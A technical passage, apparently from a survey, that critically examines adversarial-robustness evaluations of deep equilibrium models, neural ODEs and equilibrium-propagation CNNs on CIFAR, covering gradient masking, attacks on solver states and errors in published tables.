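| Training gradient | Iterations forward/backward | Clean | PGD, implicit | PGD, phantom | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit | 8/7 | 78.24% | 79.97% | 37.07% | 28.3 |
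| Implicit | 18/20 | 73.16% | 39.92% | 40.00% | 22.3 |
| Implicit | 30/30 | 81.17% | 41.51% | 37.12% | 7.6 |
| Implicit | 50/50 | 73.51% | 37.29% | 36.70% | 5.3 |
| Phantom | 8/7 | 78.03% | 48.03% | 42.67% | 35.4 |

With 18 forward iterations, the two gradients gave almost the same accuracy, as they should at an equilibrium. Square Attack, which is gradient-free, again found fewer adversarial examples than PGD on both models, as it normally does. It left 47.20% accuracy on the 18/20 model and 45.34% on the phantom-trained one. The masking resulted from how the trainer had set up the solver, and it largely disappeared when the solver converged.

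Training with phantom gradients was the repair that needed less computation. The relative residual fell to 0.04 in eight iterations, which Yang and colleagues attributed to an implicit regularising effect on Jₛ that Geng and colleagues had already described. With explicit Jacobian regularisation, the relative residual stayed above 0.6 even when Yang and colleagues raised the regularisation weight in stages from 0.4 to 3.2. At the highest weight, the spectral radius of Jₛ (the size of its largest eigenvalue) rose far above 1 from about the 65th checkpoint, while robust accuracy under PGD was more than 60%. In the phantom-trained model, the spectral radius stayed around or below 1.

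The phantom-trained model's accuracy still differs by more than five points between the two gradients, 48.03% against 42.67%. To check whether the backward solver had stopped too soon, Yang and colleagues increased its iterations from 7 to 20, which lowered the accuracy by only about one point. A relative residual of 0.04 may still be large enough to make the implicit gradient unreliable for some images, so an evaluator should not rely on the implicit gradient alone, even when the solver appears to have converged.

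### Attacks on intermediate states

The second cause of masking that Yang and colleagues identify remains even when the solver converges. Both the implicit gradient and a phantom gradient taken at the final state ignore the solver's intermediate states. This matters if the defender takes the prediction from one of those states, which is easy in a DEQ because all the states have the same shape and can go through the same readout.

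Ordinary PGD gave misleading results on the 50/50 model, for example. An early state of this model had 86.98% clean accuracy, compared with 73.51% for the final state. The early state's accuracy was 73.93% under ordinary PGD with the phantom gradient, but 12.44% under an attack aimed at the intermediate states.

Yang and colleagues classify this as gradient obfuscation. One could equally describe it as attacking the wrong classifier, since ordinary PGD used the gradient for the final state while the defender predicted from a different one. Either way, the attacker needs a gradient for the state that produces the prediction, and Yang and colleagues propose three ways to get one.

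**Simultaneous adjoint.** The attacker updates the adjoint alongside the state instead of waiting for the solver to finish. With g as the gradient of the loss at the current state, each iteration computes

v = Jₛᵀu + g − u

u ← u − β · B · v

The vector v is the residual of the adjoint equation, and β is a step size. B estimates the inverse of (Jₛ − I)ᵀ, and Broyden's method already maintains this estimate for the forward solve. After any iteration, Jₓᵀu serves as the input gradient. The method resembles the joint solver attack, but the image stays fixed while u and the state change, which avoids the coupling that makes the joint system hard to solve. Yang and colleagues prove that u converges to the correct adjoint under certain assumptions. In practice, they did not run the iteration to convergence, and they chose β to make the attack as strong as possible.

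To use unrolled intermediates, the attacker applies the phantom-gradient recipe to an earlier solver state, running k damped steps from it and backpropagating through them. The resulting gradient is only an estimate, because Broyden's method does not follow those damped steps and the recipe treats the starting state as a constant.

**Averaged gradients.** The attacker computes a gradient at every state by either method and takes the mean.

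In the phantom-trained model, the simultaneous adjoint computed from a given state always damaged that state's accuracy the most. Unrolling gave less predictable results. The strongest attack on the third state came from unrolling the first state by a single undamped step, while unrolling the third state itself produced a weak attack. Yang and colleagues suggest that a perturbation found at one state has to pass through further iterations before it does much damage. An attacker therefore can't assume that the best state to differentiate is the one the defender reads.

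They also tested two defences built from the intermediate states. The early-exit defence stops at the state that is most accurate under ordinary PGD on a separate development set. For the phantom-trained DEQ-Large, this was the third state. The ensemble defence averages all the states and sends the average through the readout. Neither defence needs extra memory, since the average can be computed from a running sum.

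Their evaluation measures each defence's robustness by its lowest accuracy under any attack, then chooses the defence with the highest minimum. This is fair to the attacker, who in a white-box test knows which readout the defender has chosen. The results below are for phantom-trained models, including DEQ-XL, a larger version with 48 million parameters.

| Model and readout | Clean | Lowest under PGD | Lowest under AutoAttack |
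|---|---|---|---|
| DEQ-Large, final state | 78.03% | 42.67% | 37.27% |
| DEQ-Large, early exit | 79.57% | 29.38% | 25.41% |
| DEQ-Large, ensemble | 79.67% | 47.12% | 48.37% |
| DEQ-XL, final state | 82.92% | 48.58% | 43.97% |
| DEQ-XL, early exit | 80.12% | 48.88% | 56.58% |
| DEQ-XL, ensemble | 81.17% | 51.70% | 54.09% |

Early exit was the best defence of DEQ-Large under ordinary PGD, at 51.90%, but the worst under the strongest attacks. The ensemble defence was the best for both models under those attacks. It was also the only readout of DEQ-Large for which averaging the gradients gave the strongest attack.

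The same rule gives 0% for the final state and the ensemble when applied to the DEQ without adversarial training. Early exit scores highest, at 1.31%, but only because it uses the first state, which also misclassifies most clean images.

### When AutoAttack was weaker than PGD

AutoAttack normally finds more adversarial examples than plain PGD, but it usually found fewer in Yang and colleagues' experiments. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model, defence and gradient they report for the two phantom-trained models, ten-step PGD reduced accuracy more than AutoAttack did. The largest gap on DEQ-Large was for the early-exit defence attacked with simultaneous adjoints at an intermediate state, where accuracy was 39.19% under PGD and 55.47% under AutoAttack.

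One reason AutoAttack usually did worse is that it optimises against one state while the defender uses another. It may also fit errors in the intermediate gradients, which are approximations. The six cases in which AutoAttack did better partly support the first explanation, because three of them used unrolling at or near the state that produced the prediction, including the final states of both models.

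It is hard to explain why, on the final state of DEQ-Large, AutoAttack with the simultaneous adjoint left accuracy at 51.48% while Square Attack alone left it at 45.34%. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, so the two runs must have differed in the classifier, the images or the number of queries.

### Comparison with feedforward networks

To compare with feedforward networks of similar size, Yang and colleagues used published results for adversarially trained ResNet-18 and the larger WideResNet-34-10.

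| Network | Parameters | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10 million | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| DEQ-Large, ensemble | 10 million | 79.67% | 47.12% | 48.37% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 48 million | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| DEQ-XL, ensemble | 48 million | 81.17% | 51.70% | 54.09% |

Yang and colleagues describe DEQs as competitive with feedforward networks, or even slightly more robust. The claim of greater robustness depends on DEQ-XL's AutoAttack result, which is almost two points above that of WideResNet-34-10. But PGD was the stronger attack on DEQ-XL. When each model is scored by the strongest attack on it, the DEQs are slightly behind, with 47.12% against 48.51% for the small networks and 51.70% against 52.19% for the large ones. Their clean accuracy is also three to five points lower.

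The DEQ figures are also less certain, because the feedforward attacks used the exact derivative of the network under test and none of the attacks on the ensemble defence did. Averaging the gradients at the separate states differs from differentiating the loss at the average state, because the loss and the readout's probabilities are nonlinear. Since the solver runs for only eight iterations, an attacker could store the whole computation, including the updates of B, and backpropagate through the average. That attack might reduce accuracy to below 47.12%.

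These results give no sign that settling makes a network more robust than a feedforward one with the same training. They do show that an adversarially trained DEQ can be genuinely robust on a large share of images, although estimates of that share rely on attacks that use approximate gradients.

### Regulating the path to equilibrium

An attacker can exploit intermediate states, so a defender might try to make them robust too. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models with Explicit Regulations*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2023) observed that adversarial training controls only the final state, so the others can drift under attack. They made two changes to DEQ-Large.

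The first is to compute the training loss at a randomly chosen solver iteration instead of the last one. Over many training steps, this trains every state to support a correct prediction. It doesn't require storing the whole path, so memory use stays constant.

The second change takes place at test time. After every second solver iteration, the defence modifies the image with ten small gradient steps that lower the entropy of the prediction (how evenly the probability is spread over the classes), then recalculates the state. The modified image must stay within 8/255 of the image received. The idea came from the observation that, in adversarially trained DEQs, more than three quarters of clean images, averaged over many attacks, gave lower-entropy predictions than their perturbed versions.

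For the evaluation, Yang and colleagues replaced the handful of intermediate attacks from 2022 with a grid of 144 PGD attacks per model, of which they report the most successful. Each attack started from one of the eight solver states, unrolled it for one to nine steps, and used one of two damping settings. The strongest attacks started from the third to fifth states, near the middle of the solve. Damped steps worked better than undamped ones, contrary to the 2022 result.

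The best models used TRADES, a form of adversarial training that also penalises differences between the predictions for a clean image and its perturbed version. All the DEQs below use early exit.

| TRADES-trained model | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 81.47% | – | 49.14% |
| DEQ-Large | 74.92% | 50.46% | 50.33% |
| DEQ-Large, entropy reduction | 73.80% | 51.41% | 50.52% |
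| DEQ-Large, random-state loss | 77.64% | 51.10% | 49.64% |
| DEQ-Large, both | 78.89% | 55.18% | 51.50% |

AutoAttack is now the stronger attack in every DEQ row. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the grid, which gave AutoAttack a more accurate gradient. This supports the view that AutoAttack was weak in 2022 because of the gradients and states it received, not because of anything special about DEQs.

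With both changes, the DEQ is 2.4 points more accurate than ResNet-18 under AutoAttack. With ordinary PGD adversarial training, however, adding both changes lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.58% to 43.79%, even though clean accuracy rose. Accuracy under PGD was 49.22%, close to the PGD result without the changes, so testing with PGD alone would have hidden the loss.

The test-time defence also needs testing against a stronger attack. The attack formula unrolls the DEQ's layer with the image held fixed and omits how the defence's modifications respond to the attacker's pixels. Yang and colleagues argue that the modifications need no special treatment because they belong to the forward pass, but their transfer experiment gives some reason for doubt. Adversarial images made against the fully defended model left 55.18% accuracy, and images made against the same network without entropy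 reduction left 55.19%. Including the defence gave the attacker practically no advantage, as one would expect if the gradient contained no information about it.

A stricter attack would differentiate through all the image modifications, which total 40 gradient steps in a complete eight-iteration solve, but the gradient could vanish or explode. An attacker could also look for perturbed images that the network misclassifies with high confidence. The predictions for these images already have low entropy, and reducing it further strengthens the wrong prediction.

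Square Attack gives some reassurance. The fully defended model kept 67.00% accuracy under it on 1,000 test images, well above the 55.18% under PGD and the 53.29% under AutoAttack's cross-entropy version of PGD. The model therefore doesn't show the gross masking of the non-converged DEQ, where Square Attack was 74 points more effective than the gradient attack. But Square Attack is usually weaker than a good gradient attack, so this result does not rule out a better white-box attack on the entropy-reduction step.

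The reversible solver of McCallum and colleagues, described earlier, provided a different remedy in 2025. It removes both causes of wrong gradients that the 2022 experiments exposed. The derivative is correct even if the solver hasn't converged, and the program can add a loss at any intermediate state, or at the average of those states, during the backward pass. The gradient could still be uninformative, but the evaluator would no longer have to search through 144 approximations to find a usable one.

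### Neural ODEs and adaptive step sizes

Researchers had found a related problem in neural ODEs two years before the DEQ study. In a neural ODE, the hidden state x changes continuously according to a differential equation, dx/dt = F(x), where a network computes F. A numerical solver starts from a state set by the image or its features, follows the equation for a fixed time, and passes the final state to the next layer or the readout. As with a DEQ, an attacker has to differentiate through an iterative solver, although the state of a neural ODE need not settle to an equilibrium.

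Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, set out to design a neural ODE that would be robust without adversarial training. They split the hidden state into two parts, x and z, which drive each other:

dz/dt = σ(Wx − γz)

dx/dt = σ(−Wᵀz − γx)

σ is an increasing activation function and γ is a small damping constant. The same weights appear in both equations with opposite signs, an arrangement known as skew-symmetry. Without σ and with γ = 0, the combined state only rotates. A perturbation then keeps its l2 length for however long the solver runs.

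A rotation keeps perturbations of the starting state the same size, whereas an attractor shrinks them. Whether a perturbation changes the label still depends on the readout.

Huang and colleagues also present a proof that the nonlinear version is Lyapunov stable. This means that for any limit on the change in the output, a small enough change in the input keeps the output change within that limit for all running times. The theorem doesn't specify how small the input change must be, so it cannot certify an image at ε = 0.031. It also assumes that γ is positive, whereas they mostly set γ to zero in their experiments.

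They built two networks from this block. SONet uses it throughout, and SOBlock uses it only as the first layer of a small ResNet. The table compares the wider versions of both, trained on clean images, with a TRADES-trained ResNet at ε = 0.031. CW, Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack, optimizes the difference between class scores instead of the cross-entropy loss. SPSA is the black-box attack described earlier.

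| Network | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | CW | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SONet | 89.36% | 61.62% | 24.25% | 11.20% | 15.10% |
| SOBlock | 91.57% | 62.35% | 55.43% | 0% | 11.68% |
| ResNet-10, TRADES | 76.29% | 45.24% | 44.70% | 39.77% | 65.97% |

Judged by PGD alone, SOBlock was more accurate and more robust than the adversarially trained network. It still led by more than ten points when PGD ran for 1,000 steps. But CW fooled it on every image, and SPSA fooled it on almost nine out of ten. Against the TRADES network, SPSA was much weaker than PGD, which is the normal pattern.

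Huang and colleagues traced the false robustness to the solver. They repeated the experiment with a larger base network, WideResNet-34-10, varying only the method that integrates the equation. Euler's method and RK4 take steps of fixed length, while Dopri5 adjusts its step length to keep the estimated error below a tolerance.

| Model | Solver | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
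| SOBlock | Euler | 94.41% | 0% | 0% |
| SOBlock | RK4 | 92.06% | 0% | 0% |
| SOBlock | Dopri5, tolerance 0.1 | 94.22% | 71.20% | 63.20% |
| SOBlock | Dopri5, tolerance 0.001 | 94.32% | 63.87% | 46.20% |
| Ordinary neural ODE | Euler | 87.04% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary neural ODE | RK4 | 87.78% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary neural ODE | Dopri5, tolerance 0.1 | 87.41% | 42.69% | 13.14% |
| Ordinary neural ODE | Dopri5, tolerance 0.001 | 87.54% | 36.19% | 7.75% |

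Two other adaptive solvers, Bosh3 and adaptive Heun, also gave SOBlock high accuracy under PGD. Skew-symmetry was neither sufficient nor necessary for this effect, since it gave no protection with fixed-step solvers, and the ordinary neural ODE also appeared partly robust with adaptive solvers.

Dopri5 computes a fourth-order and a fifth-order estimate of each step. If their scaled difference, err, is at most 1, it accepts the step. Otherwise it retries with a shorter one. The next step size is the current one multiplied by a safety factor and by err to the power −1/5, within set limits. With err = 0.5 and a safety factor of 0.9, the step size grows by about 3%. Since err depends on the state, changing the pixels also changes the step sizes.

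An adaptive ODE solver's step lengths can depend on the input, so a backward pass that treats them as constants can produce a wrong gradient. For example, suppose a solver integrates dx/dt = −x from time 0 to time 1 using two Euler steps, of length h and 1 − h. For an initial pixel value x, the output is x · h · (1 − h). Suppose that at x = 1 the solver uses h = 0.25, and that h falls by 0.005 when x rises by 0.01. With h held constant, the derivative of the output with respect to x is 0.1875. The change in h adds 0.5 × (−0.5), where 0.5 is the derivative of the output with respect to h and −0.5 is the derivative of h with respect to x. The true derivative of the computed output is therefore −0.0625. Because the two derivatives have opposite signs, PGD would move the pixel in the wrong direction if it used the first.

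The omitted term is small when the solver is accurate, because the output then hardly depends on where the steps fall. A looser tolerance makes the term larger. Huang and colleagues measured how the steps moved during an attack on the ordinary neural ODE. At a tolerance of 0.1, the solver's one intermediate time point shifted from 0.262 after the first PGD iteration to 0.244 after the thousandth. At 0.001, the first point moved only from 0.097 to 0.094, though the solver also inserted an extra step near the end. An extra step can make the output jump, a change that a derivative can't describe.

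However, the tolerance cannot be the whole explanation. Tightening it a hundredfold lowered SOBlock's accuracy under 20-step PGD only from 71.20% to 63.87%, still far from the 0% with fixed steps. With Bosh3, the accuracy barely changed and did not fall steadily. Each network was also trained with its own solver, so their weights differed too. A cleaner experiment would keep one set of weights and change the solver only during the attack.

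CW's success suggests that the loss also mattered. CW is a gradient attack that had to differentiate through the same kind of solver, and it still reduced SOBlock's accuracy to 0%, so the gradient through the solver must have contained useful information. CW differed mainly in using a loss based on score differences. Cross-entropy can saturate, as described earlier, and the remaining gradient may then be too small to stand out from the solver's numerical error. A score-difference loss avoids this. This would explain why PGD failed only when an adaptive solver was combined with cross-entropy, although Huang and colleagues did not test the two factors separately. Their contributions could be measured by running PGD on the same trained network, first with a score-difference loss and then with the solver's steps recorded and replayed at fixed lengths.

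## Attacks on networks trained with equilibrium propagation

All the DEQs that withstood PGD in the experiments above had been trained adversarially. Mansingh and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory claim that an EP-CNN resists attacks without such training. They presented the claim at a NeurIPS workshop in 2023 and released a preprint with full tables in 2024. Those tables are the main evidence on whether a network that settles to an equilibrium is inherently robust. They support the claim better than the arguments made for it do, but they also contain several errors.

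### The networks and the attacks

The EP-CNN has four convolutional layers, which settle together, and a fully connected readout that turns the final state into class scores. Mansingh and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photos with 100 classes. Training used 250 free-phase steps and 30 nudged steps. They compared it with feedforward networks of three kinds:

- The plain CNN also has four convolutional layers and a readout, but it learns by backpropagation and has batch normalisation, which rescales the activity after each convolution.
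- The adversarially trained CNNs have the same design and learn from PGD images. One had an l2 limit of 0.5 in training and the other a limit of 1.0.
- The vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches of 4 × 4 pixels and passes them through seven layers.

Each accuracy is an average over five random seeds. For PGD, Mansingh and colleagues unrolled the free phase and took 20 steps of size ε/8. They also ran the Carlini and Wagner (CW) attack and a version of AutoAttack that replaces FAB with DeepFool, an older boundary-seeking attack. They ran Square Attack separately on 600 images from each dataset.

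The CIFAR-10 results for PGD under an l2 limit are as follows:

| Network | Clean | ε = 0.07 | ε = 0.31 | ε = 0.49 | ε = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CNN | 88% | 81% | 31% | 15% | 11% |
| ViT | 85% | 77% | 48% | 36% | 19% |
| EP-CNN | 88% | 86% | 63% | 44% | 15% |
| Adversarially trained CNN (0.5) | 82% | 85% | 79% | 71% | 35% |
| Adversarially trained CNN (1.0) | 74% | 79% | 76% | 72% | 52% |

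A perturbation of l2 length 0.49, spread evenly over the image, changes each pixel value by about two brightness levels. At that length, accuracy is 44% for the EP-CNN, 15% for the plain CNN, and 71% and 72% for the adversarially trained CNNs. The perturbation needed to halve the EP-CNN's accuracy is roughly twice as long as the one needed to halve the plain CNN's. The order is the same on CIFAR-100, where accuracy at length 0.49 is 24% for the EP-CNN, 13% for the plain CNN, and 43% and 47% for the adversarially trained CNNs.

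PGD works on the EP-CNN to some extent, because the network's accuracy falls steadily as the perturbation limit ε grows, and at ε = 1.00 it is only four points above the plain CNN's. By contrast, the DEQ whose solver had not converged kept 80% accuracy however long PGD ran. Any masking in the EP-CNN must therefore be partial, but it is not known how many of the 44% of images it still classifies correctly at ε = 0.49 a better attack would cause it to misclassify.

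Mansingh and colleagues tried several update rules for equilibrium propagation and kept symmetric nudging because it did best under attack. That choice may have favoured a network with masked gradients, as may the choice of DEQ checkpoints.

### More free-phase steps

To test whether the gradient vanishes as the network settles to equilibrium, Mansingh and colleagues made adversarial images from the network's prediction after 10, 15, 20, 25, 29, 60 and 70 free-phase steps. They reasoned that a vanishing gradient would make the attack weaker as the free phase got longer. Longer free phases made the attack stronger, and the curves for 60 and 70 steps overlap within their error bars.

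This is good evidence against a vanishing gradient, which was unlikely anyway because the image stays clamped. The overlap suggests that the gradient has converged by 60 or 70 steps, but a converged gradient can still be uninformative, as in the two-unit and clipped networks described earlier.

The attacks at 10 or 20 steps are weak because they differentiate a network that has not finished settling. Their images therefore work better against that unsettled network than against the settled one.

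The test also covers only part of the 250-step free phase used in training. If one component of the gradient shrinks by 1% per update, it loses about 10% of its size between steps 60 and 70, a change the error bars could easily hide, but 84% between steps 70 and 250. Repeating the attack at 150 and 250 steps could rule this out.

### AutoAttack and the repeated row

The other argument against masking is that AutoAttack left about the same accuracy as PGD. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, a random search, so it should have lowered accuracy noticeably more if PGD had missed many adversarial examples that such a search can find. The CIFAR-10 graphs that Mansingh and colleagues cite both use l-infinity limits, so the comparison is fair in principle. But readers can't confirm it from the paper's tables, which list PGD only under l2 limits and AutoAttack only under l-infinity limits.

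The CIFAR-10 table for AutoAttack has a more serious problem. The EP-CNN's accuracies at limits of 1/255, 3/255, 5/255 and 8/255 are 86%, 63%, 44% and 15%, the same as in its l2 PGD row. No other network's figures are repeated in this way. Two attacks using different distance measures are very unlikely to produce the same four numbers by chance.

The accompanying text also suggests a copying error. It ranks both adversarially trained CNNs above the EP-CNN under AutoAttack, but at 5/255 the table lists one of them at 40% and the EP-CNN at 44%. Someone probably pasted the PGD row into the wrong table. The true figures may well be lower, since the EP-CNN's AutoAttack row for CIFAR-100 is below its PGD row in every column. The CIFAR-10 row shouldn't count as evidence until Mansingh and colleagues correct or confirm it.

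### AutoAttack against Square Attack

The CIFAR-100 tables don't have this problem and are a better test of masking than either argument above. Both attacks below use l-infinity limits.

| Network | Attack | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EP-CNN | Square Attack | 64% | 55% | 36% | 24% |
| EP-CNN | AutoAttack | 51% | 27% | 10% | 6% |
| Plain CNN | Square Attack | 60% | 42% | 18% | 12% |
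| Plain CNN | AutoAttack | 38% | 15% | 7% | 7% |
| Adversarially trained CNN (1.0) | Square Attack | 58% | 55% | 47% | 38% |
| Adversarially trained CNN (1.0) | AutoAttack | 57% | 51% | 35% | 26% |

At 3/255, Square Attack leaves the EP-CNN with 55% accuracy and AutoAttack leaves it with 27%. The gradient-based attacks therefore seem to have fooled the network on about 28% of all the images, ones that random search alone missed. With 600 images, the sampling error on the Square Attack figure is about four points either way. The plain CNN has nearly the same gap, 27 points, and nobody suspects that its gradients are masked. Part of either gap could come from a longer random search inside AutoAttack, if the separate Square Attack run used fewer queries, but a network with badly masked gradients would show little or no gap.

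The EP-CNN's gradients therefore help an attacker, as Mansingh and colleagues wanted to show, but the same rows make the network look much less robust. Under AutoAttack, it leads the plain CNN by 13 points at 1/255, 12 at 3/255 and 3 at 5/255, then trails by a point at 8/255. At 5/255, the adversarially trained CNN keeps 35%, compared with 10% for the EP-CNN. The abstract's claim of robustness comparable to adversarial training doesn't hold under this attack.

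That claim fits the Square Attack results better. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the EP-CNN keeps 47% accuracy under Square Attack, compared with 13% for the plain CNN and 50% and 55% for the adversarially trained ones. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so a useless input gradient can't explain the 34-point lead over the plain CNN, and the EP-CNN is harder to fool by random search. The repeated row should have shown how much of that lead remains under a strong gradient attack on CIFAR-10.

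The EP-CNN also did better than every other network on natural corruptions such as noise and blur, except for changes in contrast. These corruptions involve no attacker, so masking is irrelevant. However, resistance to corruptions and black-box attacks doesn't guarantee resistance to white-box attacks. Mansingh and colleagues mention LCANets, networks with a front end inspired by sparse coding, which coped with corruptions and black-box attacks but failed against white-box attacks.

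They also offer visual evidence. Large perturbations made for the EP-CNN look to them like meaningful changes to the object, while those made for the other networks don't. In their ten examples, one per class, a perturbation of l2 length 3.0 changed the EP-CNN's prediction every time. A gradient made mostly of rounding error would be unlikely to produce recognisable features, so this counts against masking, although it relies on people's judgement of a few pictures.

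### Accuracies above the clean accuracy

In the PGD table for CIFAR-10, both adversarially trained CNNs are more accurate under weak attacks than on clean images. One goes from 82% to 85% at ε = 0.07 and the other from 74% to 79%. Under AutoAttack at 1/255, their accuracies are 83% and 78%. An attacker can always submit the clean image, so accuracy under a competent attack can't exceed clean accuracy on the same images with the same weights. A few misclassified images that the attack happened to correct wouldn't account for a five-point increase.

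Perhaps the clean figures come from different training runs or a different test procedure. The error matters because part of the case for the EP-CNN is that it keeps 88% clean accuracy, whereas adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. If the first adversarially trained CNN classifies at least 85% of clean images correctly, adversarial training lowers its clean accuracy by at most three points instead of six.

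Mansingh and colleagues also average each network's accuracy over all four attacks and all attack strengths. On CIFAR-10 this gives 58% for the EP-CNN, 60% and 61% for the adversarially trained CNNs, and 43% for the plain one. Averaging the 16 attack results in the tables gives lower figures of 49%, 50%, 53% and 26%, respectively. The published averages may include perturbation sizes that appear only in the graphs. Such an average is a poor measure of robustness, because an attacker doesn't choose at random between strong and weak attacks. Including more tiny perturbations would also move every network's average closer to its clean accuracy.

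### The CW results

CW has no fixed distance limit. It looks for a change δ to the image that minimises

‖δ‖² + c · max(m, 0)

where m is the amount by which the correct class's score leads the best wrong one. A larger constant c makes the attack care more about changing the label and less about keeping δ small. Mansingh and colleagues report the accuracy left at several values of c:

| Network | CIFAR-10, c = 0.01 | CIFAR-10, c = 1.0 | CIFAR-100, c = 0.01 | CIFAR-100, c = 1.0 |
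|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CNN | 1% | 0% | 4% | 2% |
| Adversarially trained CNN (1.0) | 5% | 1% | 24% | 5% |
| ViT | 45% | 21% | 20% | 13% |
| EP-CNN | 24% | 8% | 45% | 29% |

They take the CIFAR-100 figures as a success for the EP-CNN, but the figures could equally be a sign that the attack did not work properly. CW left 29% accuracy at its strongest setting, which resembles one of the symptoms of masked gradients listed by Athalye and colleagues, the failure of an unbounded attack. Masking could be the cause, but so could too few iterations. The ViT, which has no settling process, also kept 13% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 21% on CIFAR-10.

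A third possibility is that c was too small for some networks. Suppose the lead m falls in a straight line, by k for each unit of l2 distance. While the image is still on the correct side, the objective is smallest at a distance of ck/2. The label changes at a distance of m/k, so the attack succeeds only if

c ≥ 2m/k²

With a lead of m = 5 and a slope of k = 10, c has to be at least 0.1. Dividing all the network's scores by ten changes none of its predictions, but it reduces the lead to 0.5 and the slope to 1, so c has to be at least 1. The original and rescaled networks are equally robust, yet CW at c = 0.5 fools only the original.

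EP-CNNs may well produce scores on a smaller scale. E P and Srinivasan found that equilibrium propagation gave their 13-layer network smaller and less varied weights than backpropagation gave a feedforward counterpart, with many close to zero in the deeper layers. It is unknown whether the EP-CNN's weights follow the same pattern, but if they do, a fixed c would put the attacker at a disadvantage.

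CW implementations usually search for a suitable c for each image, so the starting value should matter little. This one apparently didn't, because the EP-CNN's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 51% at c = 0.005 to 29% at c = 1.0. The ranking of the networks is also odd. On CIFAR-10 at c = 0.01, the undefended ViT keeps 45% accuracy and one adversarially trained CNN keeps 5%, but under PGD at ε = 0.49 they keep 36% and 72%. The other adversarially trained CNN's accuracy rises from 2% to 6% when c increases from 0.01 to 0.1. The optimiser probably hadn't converged. The results would be usable with more iterations, a search over c and a report of the distances needed to cause misclassification. At present they aren't good evidence that the EP-CNN is robust or that it masks its gradients.

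### Missing tests

The most useful missing result is a longer PGD attack. Twenty steps of ε/8 can move an image by at most 2.5ε, which is just enough to cross the allowed region and leaves little for refinement. Running 1,000 steps from ten random starts, with a loss based on score differences, would show how far the 44% at ε = 0.49 falls. A table of l-infinity PGD accuracies next to the corrected AutoAttack row would also be useful.

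Comparing Square Attack and PGD image by image would be more informative than comparing their totals. Suppose each attack leaves 50 of 100 images correctly classified. Both may have fooled the network on the same 50 images, or Square Attack may have succeeded on many images where PGD failed. Only the second case is evidence of masking, and the gradient is worth checking on the images where only Square Attack succeeded.

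Mansingh and colleagues call their attacks exact gradient attacks, which is a fair description of unrolling. A finite-difference check would confirm this with little compute. They could also record the residual and count the clipped first-layer units on attacked images. If the images that survive the attacks have unusually many clipped units, the 44% figure is suspect.

The plain CNN is also an imperfect control. It differs from the EP-CNN in its lack of feedback, its training rule, its batch normalisation and probably its activation function. E P and Srinivasan found that removing batch normalisation from their feedforward network lowered its clean accuracy to 89%, so this difference matters. A plain CNN without batch normalisation would remove it, and the backpropagation-trained settling network suggested earlier would isolate the effect of the training rule.

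### Basins and the uncertainty exponent

Mansingh and colleagues suggest that the higher uncertainty exponent α described earlier causes the extra robustness. Even if the robustness is real, it is doubtful that α can explain it.

If images are spread evenly on both sides of a smooth boundary between two labels, the share within a distance ε of the boundary is proportional to ε, so α = 1. A rougher boundary, with finely interleaved regions, gives a lower α, and no boundary gives a higher one as long as the images are evenly spread. An ordinary feedforward network with a smooth or piecewise flat boundary therefore already has the maximum α. An EP-CNN could still be more robust because fewer of its images lie near the boundary, but the difference would come from the constant in front of ε^α, or from where the images lie, rather than from the basins' fractal structure.

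Between ε = 0.07 and ε = 0.31 in the PGD table, the EP-CNN's accuracy loss grows from 2 to 25 points, which gives a rough exponent of 1.7. The plain CNN's loss grows from 7 to 57 points, an exponent of about 1.4. Both exceed 1, which suggests that images are relatively scarce close to the boundaries. But the EP-CNN's 2-point loss is a difference between two rounded numbers and could be anything from 1 to 3 points, so the EP-CNN's exponent could be anywhere from 1.4 to 2.2. These estimates also leave out any adversarial examples that PGD missed, so they can't serve as independent evidence that the robustness is real.

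It isn't clear that the EP-CNN has several basins for one image. If it has only one, the hypothesis doesn't apply. This could be tested by clamping the same image and letting the network settle from many different initial states.

### How feedback could filter a perturbation

Feedback can suppress some perturbations without any basins. Take two layers without activation functions, where the first receives the clamped input u and feedback from the second:

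s₁ = u + Wᵀs₂, s₂ = W s₁

Solving the two equations shows that an input direction with singular value σ in W reaches the second layer with a gain of σ/(1 − σ²), provided σ is below 1. Without feedback the gain would be σ. Feedback raises the gain from 0.8 to 2.22 when σ = 0.8, but only from 0.2 to 0.21 when σ = 0.2. This increases the influence of the strong direction from 4 times that of the weak one to almost 11 times.

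A perturbation along weak directions therefore matters less relative to the features that the weights respond to most. This could be what Mansingh and colleagues mean when they say settling removes small perturbations. It would also fit their pictures, since an attacker would do best to push along the strong directions, and changes in those directions may look like real features. But feedback amplifies a perturbation along a strong direction as much as it amplifies the image's own signal there, so it gives no protection against an attacker who finds that direction, and the gradient points towards it. Real networks clip their units, so this linear example is only suggestive.

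### Nudging as adversarial training

The training rule could also be responsible. Zach (2025), in *Strengthening the Internal Adversarial Robustness in Lifted Neural Networks*, studies networks that find their activities z by minimising a potential U, which is zero when every layer agrees with the forward pass. One of the training methods he analyses first looks for the internal state that solves

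maximise ℓ(z) − U(z)/β

and then adjusts the weights to lower the result. The maximisation is an attack on the hidden layers. It raises the loss as far as it can without moving the state too far from the forward pass, and a larger β allows it to move further.

In equilibrium propagation, a nudge of −β moves the network's state toward higher loss. Training with negative nudges alone would therefore be a kind of adversarial training, although the image itself stays unchanged. The EP-CNN, however, is trained with both −β and +β nudges, and the +β nudge moves the state toward lower loss, which nearly cancels the adversarial effect. For a single unit, let U = (z − a)²/2 and ℓ = (z − y)²/2, where a is the forward value and y the target. With β = 0.1, the negative nudge multiplies the ordinary loss by 1.11 and the positive nudge multiplies it by 0.91. The average is 1.01 times the ordinary loss.

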